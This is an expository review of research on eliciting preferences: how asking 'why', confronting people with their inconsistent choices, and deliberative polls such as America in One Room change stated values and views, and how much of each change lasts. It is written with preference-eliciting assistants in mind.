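Questions seem especially unlikely to disturb people's values. Bardi and Goodwin, who write about how values change, describe them as central to the self and so probably harder to change than attitudes. They also hold that people know what their values are, and that researchers can measure them by asking how important each one is.

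*Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) suggests that values may be truisms, beliefs that almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied truisms such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. In a podcast interview (Opinion Science, *Values with Greg Maio*), Maio recalls McGuire's finding that people agreed strongly with these beliefs, often could not justify them, and quickly reversed their position after reading a paragraph or two of opposing arguments. Maio wondered whether helpfulness, freedom and equality were similar. He says people often cite a value to support an argument but can rarely explain the value itself.

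Frost's doctoral thesis, *The Use of Social Values* (2006), which Maio supervised, explains why a value can matter so much to people who haven't worked out arguments for it. On Maio and Olson's account, the value's importance comes from strong feelings and memories of acting on it. Adults also teach values in an all-or-nothing way. They don't tell children to be a little bit honest, so children have no reason to weigh the arguments for and against honesty.

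If people lack ready-made reasons, asking for reasons should change their ratings, because they will be working out the case for the first time. In their first experiment, Maio and Olson found that it did. In the second, they gave some participants supporting reasons beforehand, and being asked for reasons did not change those participants' ratings. In the third, they found the effect across a range of personality differences. Ratings made after giving reasons also predicted related attitudes less well than ratings made before, but only among high self-monitors, people who readily adjust their behaviour to suit their company.

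The second experiment is the most persuasive, because Maio and Olson gave participants the supporting reasons they believed were missing and the effect went away. But participants might simply have repeated those reasons, in which case their ratings would hold steady because the experimenters had given them the answer. None of the three experiments set out to test how long a change in ratings lasts, so they leave open whether the rating before or after the exercise would better match what the person says next month.

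Ratings can also change without a change in value priorities. If someone rates equality, freedom and helpfulness one point lower after trying to justify them, the order of the three stays the same, and a system choosing between equality and freedom would make the same choice. In the interview, Maio says that most researchers on values care about the relative differences, because almost everyone calls the same ideals important.

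Poorly supported values should be easy to attack as well as easy to unsettle. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) tested this with equality in *The vulnerability of values to attack*. In the first experiment, some participants came up with arguments for equality or replies to arguments against it, and others did no preparation. A message attacking equality was then less persuasive to those who had prepared. In the second experiment, participants read reasons for and against equality, wrote replies, or did both, and those who did both were the most resistant. The preparation seems to have worked by helping people argue back while they read the message.

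Maio told Opinion Science that unprepared people's ratings of equality moved by roughly 30 to 50 per cent after they read a couple of pages of argument against it, much of it about hiring and quotas. He said he couldn't remember the exact numbers.

Giving reasons unsettled values in the 1998 experiments and protected them in 2003, but the tasks were different. In 1998, people examined why they held a value and then rated it. In 2003, the people who wrote something were building a defence, and the test was whether a later message could sway them. The same person could show both effects if her rating changes as she works out her reasons and is then harder to shift because she has them. The wording of a prompt matters a good deal. "Why is equality important to you?" encourages people to defend the value, while "How important is equality to you, and why?" leaves room for them to find that it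 matters less than they thought.

Reasons may also affect whether people act on a value. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) tested whether people act on a value more when they have reasons for it in mind than when they think about the value alone. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) then looked at what the reasons were about. In one of their four experiments, participants gave reasons for valuing equality in a situation that was either a typical or an unusual example of the value. Everyone then divided points between members of groups created for the experiment. People who had considered the typical situation divided the points more equally than people who had considered the unusual one or had only been reminded of the value.

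This is a reason for anyone storing value priorities to ask about concrete cases and record each case with its answer. Frost describes a supporting argument by Seligman and Katz, who found that people rate a value such as the sanctity of life differently depending on whether the issue is abortion or capital punishment.

Quick answers aren't necessarily neutral either. In a thesis on effort and values, Van Berkel had participants evaluate values superficially. They rated hierarchy values as more important, but their ratings of equality values did not shift. Another study in the thesis tried to reduce mental effort by tiring people out first, and found no significant difference in their ratings.

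### When reasons make answers less consistent

In the poster experiment, giving reasons shifted many students' preferences the same way, towards the posters of the cats and the balloon. Giving reasons can also make each person's answers less consistent without changing the group average. Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone reported in 1996 that people who analyse their reasons vary how much weight they give to each feature of what they are judging.

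Suppose someone is choosing between two flats and scores each out of 10 for light and for rent, with a higher rent score meaning a lower rent. She normally gives the two features equal weight, but when she explains her reasons, she gives 70 per cent of the weight to the feature she thinks of first, which is rent on Monday and light on Thursday.

| Flat | Light | Rent | Equal weights | Monday (rent 70%) | Thursday (light 70%) |
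|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top floor | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Ground floor | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

She prefers the ground floor on Monday and the top floor on Thursday. An estate agent who relied on her Monday preference would show her the wrong flat. But her average scores over the two days are 6.0 and 5.5, the same as she would have given with equal weights, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that giving reasons had no effect on her.

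In 2009, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis reported a similar problem with deliberation in general, finding that people who deliberated made less consistent preference judgements than people who did not. (Whether a person's judgements agree with one another is a separate question from Dijksterhuis's claim that distraction improves them.)

Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, describe work by Halberstadt and Levine in which people predicted the winners of college basketball games, a task where accuracy is not a matter of taste. Those who thought about their reasons did worse than those who went with their gut. This could be because the weight they gave each factor shifted, or because they consistently focused on the wrong factors. The work also measured predictions rather than preferences.

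The two kinds of disturbance need different remedies. If the flat-hunter's weights vary at random, a system can ask her on several days and average her answers, which brings the scores back to 6.0 and 5.5. If explaining her reasons always makes her think of the rent, the average of ten such conversations will still favour the ground-floor flat.

### Why careful thought can also make a view last

Research on attitude strength seems to contradict much of this. In a 1995 review, Petty, Haugtvedt and Smith argued that attitudes people form by thinking carefully about a message last longer, resist later attack better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed with little thought. Psychologists call this careful thinking "elaboration".

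Researchers can check whether people are thinking carefully about a message by varying the quality of its arguments. Good arguments should persuade careful thinkers and bad ones should not, but the difference will be small among people who are barely paying attention. Priester, Godek and colleagues (2004) used this method in *Brand Congruity and Comparative Advertising* to show that advertisements comparing two dissimilar brands make people think more about the message.

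A Purdue University dissertation, *Opening the mind before it closes*, found that people also think more carefully about a persuasive message when they consider it in light of values that matter to them, and that the attitudes they form are harder to change later. People did not need to see the new attitude as an expression of their core values to think more carefully about the message.

These findings are compatible with Wilson's because they come from studies that gave people new information, which Wilson's did not. Someone who reads a message about a new tax builds an attitude from its facts and arguments, and can recall them if someone challenges her. When someone explains why she likes a Monet, her reasons may fit her reaction badly, and then nothing sustains the new attitude once she stops thinking about them.

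Maio and Olson's second experiment is the best evidence for this explanation because it varied whether people had supporting material while still asking them for reasons. Only people without the material changed their preferences.

An experiment by Thorsteinson and Withrow also fits, although they designed it for another purpose. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, for four seconds each. The best apartment had nine good points and three bad, the worst had three good and nine bad, and the other two had six of each. The remaining three facts about each apartment were neutral or the same for all. One group then spent four minutes listing reasons for liking and disliking the apartments. The other groups thought for four minutes without writing, did a distracting memory task, or rated the apartments immediately. The ratings did not differ significantly between the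 groups.

These students had no earlier reaction to explain, and the information they needed for their reasons was already in words. But the experiment had roughly 38 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it didn't test whether the ratings lasted. In a second experiment, a memory aid improved decisions compared with unaided thinking. Some of what looks like harm from deliberation may therefore come from forgetting the facts, which a system can prevent by keeping them on the screen.

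Whoever picks the material people are given has some influence over the preferences they form. An assistant that offers three arguments for equality before asking about it may get a steadier answer, but some of that steadiness will come from the assistant's choice of arguments.

### Distraction is not better than thinking

The claim that distraction beats conscious thought is often cited alongside Wilson's experiments, but it has held up much less well. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, counted 55 published experiments that compared the two. Distraction did better in 25, conscious thought did better in four, and there was no significant difference in 26. They also noticed that in all but one of the studies where distraction did better, the people who deliberated did no better than chance. The supposed benefit of distraction may therefore have come from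 deliberators doing unusually badly.

Nieuwenstein and van Rijn initially assumed that the effect was real and tried to find it. An earlier analysis, co-written by Dijksterhuis, had identified the conditions in which the effect was strongest, such as showing the facts quickly and using a word-search puzzle as the distraction. They met all these conditions in an experiment with 48 students, who each made one choice after deliberating and one after doing a puzzle. Distraction gave no advantage. Further experiments tried tired participants and more complicated choices, and the only significant difference favoured conscious thought. An exploratory analysis suggested that men and women might respond differently, which would need a separate test.

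In *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, Calvillo and Penaloza (2009) avoided relying on anyone's judgment of which car was best by making one car at least as good as the others on every feature and better on some. That car should be the best choice however a person weights the features. When each car had 12 features, 18 of 20 people who deliberated chose it, as did 16 of 20 who were distracted by other problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because nearly everyone chose correctly, they made the task harder in two further experiments, and distraction still didn't help.

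An assistant therefore has no good reason to give its user a puzzle before asking for a decision. Wilson's claim about explaining is unaffected.

### When to be careful with "why?"

The ratings of evidence in this table take account of how directly researchers tested each condition and how many separate teams did so.

| Condition | Expected effect of asking why | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
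| The person knows little about the subject | The answer moves towards whatever reasons come to mind | Moderate; people were not assigned their level of knowledge |
| Feelings and beliefs disagree | The answer moves towards beliefs, which suits practical choices better than matters of enjoyment | Moderate |
| A long gap before the person acts | The answer may predict later behaviour less well | Mixed, especially for brands |
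| A value the person has never had to defend | The importance rating changes | Fairly good for the immediate change; weak on how long it lasts |
| A value with supporting reasons to hand | Little change, and more resistance to later attack | Fairly good, but mostly from one group of researchers |
| Several features with no settled weighting | Answers vary more from one occasion to the next | Moderate |
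| New information to think through | A longer-lasting view | Good for persuasive messages; weaker for personal tastes |

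## Working through trade-offs and contradictions

An assistant could ask a user how much more rent they would pay for a shorter commute, rather than why they like a flat. It could also point out that they rejected one flat for being dark and then saved a darker one, and ask which choice they still agree with. People can answer either question without explaining their tastes, so they have less need to rely on whatever reasons are easiest to put into words. Questions like these seem to make answers steadier. But most of the evidence comes from studies of choices about cars, phones and gambles, and people may give steadier answers partly because they want to look consistent.

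### Choosing before explaining

In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) tested whether people describe their preferences better after making some realistic decisions. They kept the task about as complicated as real shopping, with 53 aspects to consider for cars and 22 for mobile phones.

Each person completed three tasks. In one, they made choices from which the researchers inferred their preferences, as in conjoint analysis, which uses choices between whole products to estimate how much each feature matters to someone. In another, they filled in a structured questionnaire called Casemap. In the third, they described their preferences in their own words. Hauser and colleagues designed all three tasks so that it was in participants' interest to answer accurately. They also rotated the order, so some people described their preferences before making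 any choices and others afterwards. One to three weeks later, they asked everyone which cars or phones they would consider.

The preferences people described after making challenging decisions predicted these later answers better. People who described their preferences before making the decisions also gave less accurate descriptions afterward. This may be because someone who has said that safety matters most to her keeps saying so even after choosing three cars for their looks. Hauser and colleagues conclude that consumers learn what they want by making realistic choices.

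This agrees with Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, in which preferences between irritating noises settled fastest among students who faced hard trade-offs. It also suggests why rating every attribute of a college course helped so little in Wilson and Schooler's study. A student can rate the teacher, the timetable and the reading list highly without deciding which she would give up for the others.

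The follow-up has two weaknesses. It asked what people would consider buying rather than what they bought. Everyone had also done the decision tasks by then, and those tasks may have shaped their preferences. Someone who spends a session choosing between cars could form a taste for hybrids during it and still have it two weeks later. The earlier choices would predict the later answer very well whether the session had uncovered that taste or created it.

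The practical warning is mainly about order. UNSW BusinessThink's *Are your customers revealing their true preferences?*, published by one of the researchers' business school, applies this warning to focus groups and interviews, which often ask people to state their preferences without preparation. Blair and colleagues cite Hauser's study in support of reflective dialogue, but their system asks users to explain their judgements from the first example. Hauser's results are a reason to try a version that collects several judgements before asking for explanations.

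Medical decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that describe treatment options and their likely results. Some include a similar exercise, called values clarification. Someone with a worn knee might state how much daily pain they would accept to avoid an operation, or whether a quick recovery matters more to them than a lower risk of complications. Researchers can then check whether the patient's choice of treatment matches these values, how unsure the patient feels (known as decisional conflict) and whether they later regret the decision.

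A match between a patient's stated values and her treatment is ambiguous, because she may have adjusted those values to suit a treatment she already favoured, as the students in the job experiment adjusted their ratings. A trial could check for this by asking about values before the exercise and again some weeks later.

### When three choices form a circle

Some contradictions can be resolved in several ways, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose a parent ranks three nurseries on distance, fees and garden.

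| Nursery | Distance | Fees | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Birch | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Cedar | Worst | Middle | Best |

A parent compares nurseries two at a time and picks the one that is better on more features. She prefers Ash to Birch for its distance and garden, Birch to Cedar for its distance and fees, and Cedar to Ash for its fees and garden. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle that leaves her with no favourite. Economists call such a cycle an intransitive preference.

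She can remove the contradiction by reversing any one of the three choices.

| Choice she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Cedar over Ash | Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| Ash over Birch | Birch, Cedar, Ash |
| Birch over Cedar | Cedar, Ash, Birch |

All three orders are perfectly consistent, and each puts a different nursery first. A rule of changing as few answers as possible doesn't help, because every repair takes one change. (Reversing two choices produces the other three possible orders, and reversing all three produces another circle.)

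She needs a view on the trade-off between distance, fees and the garden. If she gives 2 points for best, 1 for middle and 0 for worst, every nursery scores 3. Counting distance double puts Ash first with 5 points and gives the full order in the first row. Counting fees double gives the second row, and counting the garden double gives the third. If software detected the circle in her preferences and suggested she had made a mistake about Cedar and Ash, it would in effect be choosing Ash for her.

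People can also get stuck when the same question is put in two ways, as Kahneman's respondents did with the epidemic problem. In two studies, researchers described the options in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. The share of people who chose the risky option after seeing both descriptions fell between the shares for each description alone. One of the researchers, Druckman, treated the answer to the double description as the preference with the framing removed. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky were more cautious, and said only that the double description might be more helpful because it draws attention to both sides of the outcome. Their caution seems right, since an answer that averages the effects of two framings is still partly a product of both.

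### Showing people their own contradictions

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make 37 choices about imaginary retirement investments. Many of the choices offered the same options in a different form. For example, one screen described a plan in two steps, as an even chance of getting $150,000 a year in retirement or going to a second draw, which gave an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. Another screen described the same plan in one step, as a 50 per cent chance of $150,000, a 25 per cent chance of $108,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $52,000. A student who chooses this plan over a riskier one on the first screen, but chooses the riskier one on the second, contradicts herself.

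The computer then showed the two decisions side by side, and the student judged whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who thought the choices should match could go with either one. She could also change her mind and keep both, or swap both. When the computer found a circle, the student could rank the options or tick a box to decline. Each session covered the contradictions, then the circles, and then repeated both steps.

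The 237 students who attended a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 per cent of their contradictions and 73 per cent of their circular preferences. Before the investment choices, Benjamin and colleagues had told the students about a game-show winner who prefers the first pile of prizes to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way. When students declined to rank the options in a circle, they mostly said they didn't know what they preferred or found it too hard, and in a fifth of cases they said they felt as the winner did.

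The Cornell students never saw the rules they were breaking, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules first. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and used small gambles for real money. Participants first saw abstract rules illustrated with coloured circles. The transitivity rule, for instance, was that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should get A when the choice is between A and C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They then chose between gambles selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing.

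On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each of the six rules. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to whether participants followed it. They broke a rule 30 per cent of the time when they had accepted it and 24 per cent of the time when they had declined it, a gap that could be due to chance.

When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent. For transitivity alone, which produced only 41 conflicts, they changed their choices in 66 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 5 per cent. The most popular rule, which 90 per cent of participants accepted, prescribes the gamble with the better chance of winning more than any given amount. Yet participants left about half of its conflicts as they were. Gambles of this kind combine several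 prizes and probabilities, so people may not have seen how the rule applied.

People probably left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to sort out. They left 33 per cent of the first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of the last.

### Pleasing the experimenter

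A person who sees two of her answers side by side in an experiment may guess that she is supposed to make them match. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, says that the main ways of running such experiments involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". If people revise out of politeness or embarrassment, their revised answers reveal little about what they want.

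Benjamin and colleagues tried to check whether the question itself made people revise their choices by also asking it about pairs of choices that already agreed. People changed these only 1.9 per cent of the time, so the question alone doesn't make them change their answers aimlessly. But someone eager to look consistent would also leave a consistent pair alone, so the check rules out aimless revision better than it rules out a concern for appearances.

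Some details of the design may have added to the pressure. People read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, and Benjamin and colleagues now think "and" would have been more neutral. Equivalent options also had the same letter on different screens, which hinted at the expected answer. The researchers suggest offering people the chance to change a revised answer back to the original, which would be a fairer test because the pressure would then favor the original answer.

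Nielsen and Rehbeck's control addresses the problem more directly. They also offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as a rule that gives you C over A because you chose A over B and B over C. Only about 10 per cent accepted these. Those who did were then shown, in the same neutral wording, where their choices conflicted with the opposite rules. If people simply try to match their choices to whatever rule is on the screen, they should do it for these rules too.

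A shorter online version with 500 people used one of the six rules, independence, and its opposite. Independence says that someone who prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris should also prefer a raffle ticket with a 1 in 4 chance of winning the Rome trip to an otherwise identical ticket for the Paris trip.

| Conflicts with | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
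|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six rules, laboratory (468) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people were more than twice as likely to change their choices to fit a sensible rule as to fit its opposite. The difference was largest for transitivity, where nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite rule, and people dropped that rule in half of the 22 conflicts. So a wish to obey rules can't explain most of the changes people made to fix circular choices.

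Online, however, people changed their choices to fit independence and its opposite equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers from a less attentive group, and people who understood the task better were indeed less likely to accept the opposite rule. Even so, people changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with a rule designed to be unappealing, so revising a choice to fit a rule this abstract is weak evidence of what anyone wants.

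Another online result is consistent with this. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 against 17 per cent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some of the lower scorers may have been deferring to the rule, or they may have welcomed help with a hard decision. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make.

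Earlier experiments that gave people arguments on both sides found less support for the rules. In one that Benjamin and colleagues review, Slovic and Tversky gave participants arguments for and against independence. Participants rated the argument against it as more compelling, even in a problem where most of them had chosen in line with it. A rule can seem more appealing when people don't hear the objections to it.

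Some evidence suggests that revision also helps when nobody points out a contradiction. Breig and Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice, then let them revise some of their answers. On an index where 1 means complete agreement with the standard theory of rational choice, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. This is perhaps a fair guess at the minimum effect of reconsidering without any pressure to conform.

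The Cornell students also left some contradictions unresolved. They broke one rule at about the same rate at the start (13.9 per cent) and the end (14.2 per cent). That rule requires people to make the same later choices whether or not they gave up a safe alternative to reach them. An investor who has turned down a guaranteed income may feel differently about the next risk, and many people would think that reasonable. Students who were only trying to look consistent should have fixed these contradictions along with the others.

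### A few weeks later

The Cornell study shows most directly what happens to revised answers over time. These are the results for the students who came to both sessions.

| | First session, before revising | First session, after | Second session, before revising | Second session, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, share of those possible | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Circles per person, out of 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

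Contradictions fell by 11.4 percentage points in the first session and were still 7.3 points below their starting level when the students came back, so raw retention was 64 per cent. Retention for circles was only about 30 per cent. All the students went through the revisions, so there is no comparison group.

The students can't simply have remembered their answers, because the improvement also appeared among the four-fifths who saw different sums of money the second time. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had learned to try harder to avoid contradictions. If so, the improvement may only reflect training in consistency, which may also explain the results of the market experiments that eliminated preference reversals.

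A better test is whether revising led each student to the same choices on both occasions. Before revising, 68.1 per cent of a student's choices in the second session matched those in the first. After revising, 72.2 per cent did. The fairest comparison is among students who saw the same sums both times, and their match rate rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent, a real but modest gain. The 77.7 per cent figure compares answers that students had revised on both occasions, so someone who revises her answers today and answers without help next month might well match less often.

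The revisions did not clearly make the students more cautious or more daring. The students chose the riskier option slightly more often as the sessions went on, but their underlying attitude to risk, as estimated by a statistical model of their choices, did not change systematically. In the model, most of them were fairly comfortable with risk from the beginning, and random errors had made them look more cautious than they were. The variance of those errors fell by about 70 per cent by the end. If the model is right, the students' choices became less random without a shift in their preferences, though the model's assumptions may not hold for older people with real savings.

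Benjamin and colleagues found no format among their seven that gave the revised answer from the start and so would let an assistant skip the revising. People did not even tend to revise towards the choices they had made in the simpler formats.

The students' explanations give some support to both views of where preferences come from. After revising a contradiction, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake when they first chose, which fits the idea that they already had a preference to uncover. But 38 per cent of the time, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted.

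## Balanced information and discussion with other people

The Cornell students who revised their choices had only their own earlier answers to work with. Other people can supply facts a person didn't know and objections she hadn't thought of. They can also sway her simply by agreeing with one another. Deliberative polls are useful for studying these effects because some organisers asked the same people the same questions again months later. The results range from views that lasted in full to views that had almost entirely disappeared.

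### A weekend in Dallas

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll held at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. The research organisation NORC recruited 523 registered voters from across the United States to take part, and another 844 as a control group. Before seeing any material, participants rated policy proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A politically mixed committee had checked the briefing for balance and accuracy.

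In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned participants to moderated groups of about 13, which stayed together from Thursday to Sunday. Participants discussed each of the five subjects in their small groups and in plenary sessions, where they questioned experts or decision-makers with differing views. The two kinds of session alternated, and each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants rated the proposals again just before going home. The control group answered essentially the same questions without receiving the briefing or attending the weekend. Both groups rated the proposals once more in July 2020, about ten months later.

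Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of these 26 into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' average scores, with raw retention calculated from the published changes.

| Subject | Before | Right after | Ten months later | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
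| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None; it ended slightly on the other side of its starting point |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The apparent exception, health, is uncertain because the weekend moved the health score by only 0.23 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Its true retention could be far below 96 per cent or well above 100. Even rounding affects the figure, since the averages in the table give 92 per cent. The shifts on immigration and foreign policy are a better guide to whether changes last because they were four or five times as large, and most of both had disappeared by July.

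Fishkin and colleagues found that the lasting effects on policy views "appear to wash out" when they compared participants' changes after ten months with the control group's. The overall score ended only 0.09 points from where it began, and a slight drift in the control group would be enough to account for that. The overall figure of 33 per cent therefore may not mean that a third of the change survived.

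### What the average hides

Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. These movements partly cancelled out, leaving an overall shift of 0.27 points.

Movements by different people cancel out in the same way. Participants who started out fairly conservative tended to move left, and fairly liberal ones tended to move right. Suppose the Democrats in a room average 2 before the weekend, 3 right after it and 2 again the following summer, while the Republicans average 8, 7 and 8. If the two parties are the same size, the combined average is 5 every time, although both parties moved a full point and then back.

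In Dallas, the parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 divisive proposals. Republican opinion on the most hardline immigration proposals changed by about 40 percentage points, as did Democratic opinion on the most ambitious redistribution plans. Participants also felt more warmly towards the other party. By July, both sides had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and their feelings about each other had cooled again.

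### What lasted instead

The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on how much people engaged with politics. Participants followed the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which parties controlled the House and the Senate in July 2020. This knowledge had not increased over the weekend, so they probably learned it on their own afterwards.

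The participants' voting intentions also differed from the control group's. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent of the control group. Part of that difference existed from the start, because the participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated than the controls. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group's data to build a statistical model that predicted people's votes from their original policy views, party, background and opinions of the two candidates. The model still underestimated Biden's support among the participants, mainly those slightly to the left of centre.

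Fishkin and colleagues attribute about two percentage points of extra support for Biden to the leftward shift in policy views over the weekend, or about six points among people near the middle. The shift therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the groups. Even these estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced both the shift and the vote.

Policy scores were more closely related to voting among the participants than in the control group. The relationship was strongest for the scores from July 2020, after most of the shift had faded, although July was also the closest of the three surveys to the election, which gave those scores an advantage. Even so, the participants' considered views from September 2019 would probably have predicted their votes less well than the views they gave the following summer.

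### Three months later, and online

A later poll in the same series, on how the United States runs its elections, had more encouraging results. More than 500 people took part by video, and software managed their small-group discussions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up report gives these percentages of participants who agreed before the discussions, right after them and about three months later.

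| Proposal or statement | Before | Right after | Three months later | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people convicted of felonies when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
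| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% | 90% |

Here too, the parties differed in ways the averages don't show. Support for ballot audits rose from 43 to 55 per cent among Democrats over the three months, but by only 4 points among Republicans, most of whom were already in favour. Republican support for felons' voting rights rose from 35 to 57 per cent and then fell to 48, leaving a party that had firmly opposed the idea almost evenly divided.

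However, the organisers reported policy results only for the proposals on which the change was still significant after three months, compared with the change in the control group. A list chosen this way would show fairly high retention even if most of the other shifts had disappeared. The results show that some considered views on election rules last for three months after the weekend, but not what share of them do.

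The shorter wait and the subject may each explain part of the contrast with Dallas. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign in which immigration and health care came up constantly. They probably heard much less about ballot audits.

Two other polls in the series followed up with their participants. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues describe an online poll on climate change with nearly 1,000 participants and nearly 700 controls, and a follow-up a year later at the mid-term elections. They set out to test whether the parties moved closer together, whether identifiable reasons lay behind the changes of opinion, and whether participants became more likely to vote in line with their considered priorities. None of these hypotheses concerns how much of each person's change of opinion lasted. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation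 Among First-Time Voters*, Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" among more than 400 first-time voters who took part in a 2024 poll and were surveyed before and after that year's election. Her summary gives no figures and mentions no control group, so it adds little evidence that opinion changes last.

### A year in Hungary and six months in Canada

Organisers of a deliberative poll in the Kaposvár district of Hungary brought 108 residents together in June 2008 to discuss unemployment and European integration. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, compare 90 of them with 96 people who had expressed interest but did not attend. Both groups answered the same 20 opinion questions before the event and again in August 2009.

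Half of the 20 answers changed significantly over the weekend, but Lengyel and colleagues attribute a lasting effect to the poll on only two. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 per cent, but fell to 59 per cent a year later. The share who thought that government has a duty to provide jobs for all fell from 38 to 17 per cent, then rose to 43 per cent.

Other results show that raw retention can be badly misleading. Support for higher government spending, even if it meant higher taxes, rose from 28 to 34 per cent over the weekend and reached 42 per cent a year later, a raw retention of 233 per cent. But support had also risen in the control group, probably because a financial crisis had hit Hungary in the meantime.

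One of the two lasting effects concerned the share of taxes that the EU should distribute. Participants' average answer went from 10 per cent to 23, then settled at 19, while the control group barely moved, from 15 to 16. The other concerned support for an open market. Participants became keener on it and then returned to roughly their original view, but the control group had meanwhile turned against it. If the poll caused the difference, it did so by protecting an old opinion rather than leaving people with a new one. Two effects out of 20 is not many in any case, since Lengyel and colleagues counted anything significant at the 10 per cent level, and about two in 20 would pass that test by chance. (The participants' change on EU taxes passed a stricter one.)

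They also added up how far each person's answers had moved over the year, in either direction. Participants' answers had moved no further than the control group's. So the original answers predicted answers a year later about as well for people who had deliberated as for people who hadn't.

The most durable result comes from a longer event in Edmonton, Canada. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, studied a citizens' panel on energy and climate. Such a panel is similar to a deliberative poll but ends with joint recommendations. This one met for 42 hours over six Saturdays in 2012, and 55 people stayed to the end. They rated their support for five kinds of policy from 1 to 4. Average support for energy-efficient travel fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and was 3.22 six months later. Support for renewable energy fell from 3.69 to 3.40, then to 3.37. Raw retention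 was above 100 per cent for both because support had fallen further by six months. Support for the other three policies did not change significantly.

These shifts involve about 45 people, and the drop in support for energy-efficient travel at the end of the panel narrowly missed statistical significance. No control group answered all three surveys. At six months, an ordinary opinion poll found that residents' average support for the two policies was 3.27 and 3.26, close to the panel's final ratings. The panel members had started out more enthusiastic than their neighbours and ended up with roughly the same views. Boulianne and colleagues point out that going home to less enthusiastic friends would have reinforced the new view. Some of the panel's early enthusiasm may also have been a temporary feeling that led people to sign up for six Saturdays of discussion, and it might have faded without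 any discussion.

The panel members had also written recommendations that the city had promised to consider. Boulianne and colleagues think the length of the event and the shared writing may explain why the views lasted. They cite an earlier experiment in which opinions changed among people who had to write a joint statement but not among those who only voted. They also cite an Irish study of a one-day event in which the changes had faded nine months later.

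### Why fading matters more for a profile than for a public consultation

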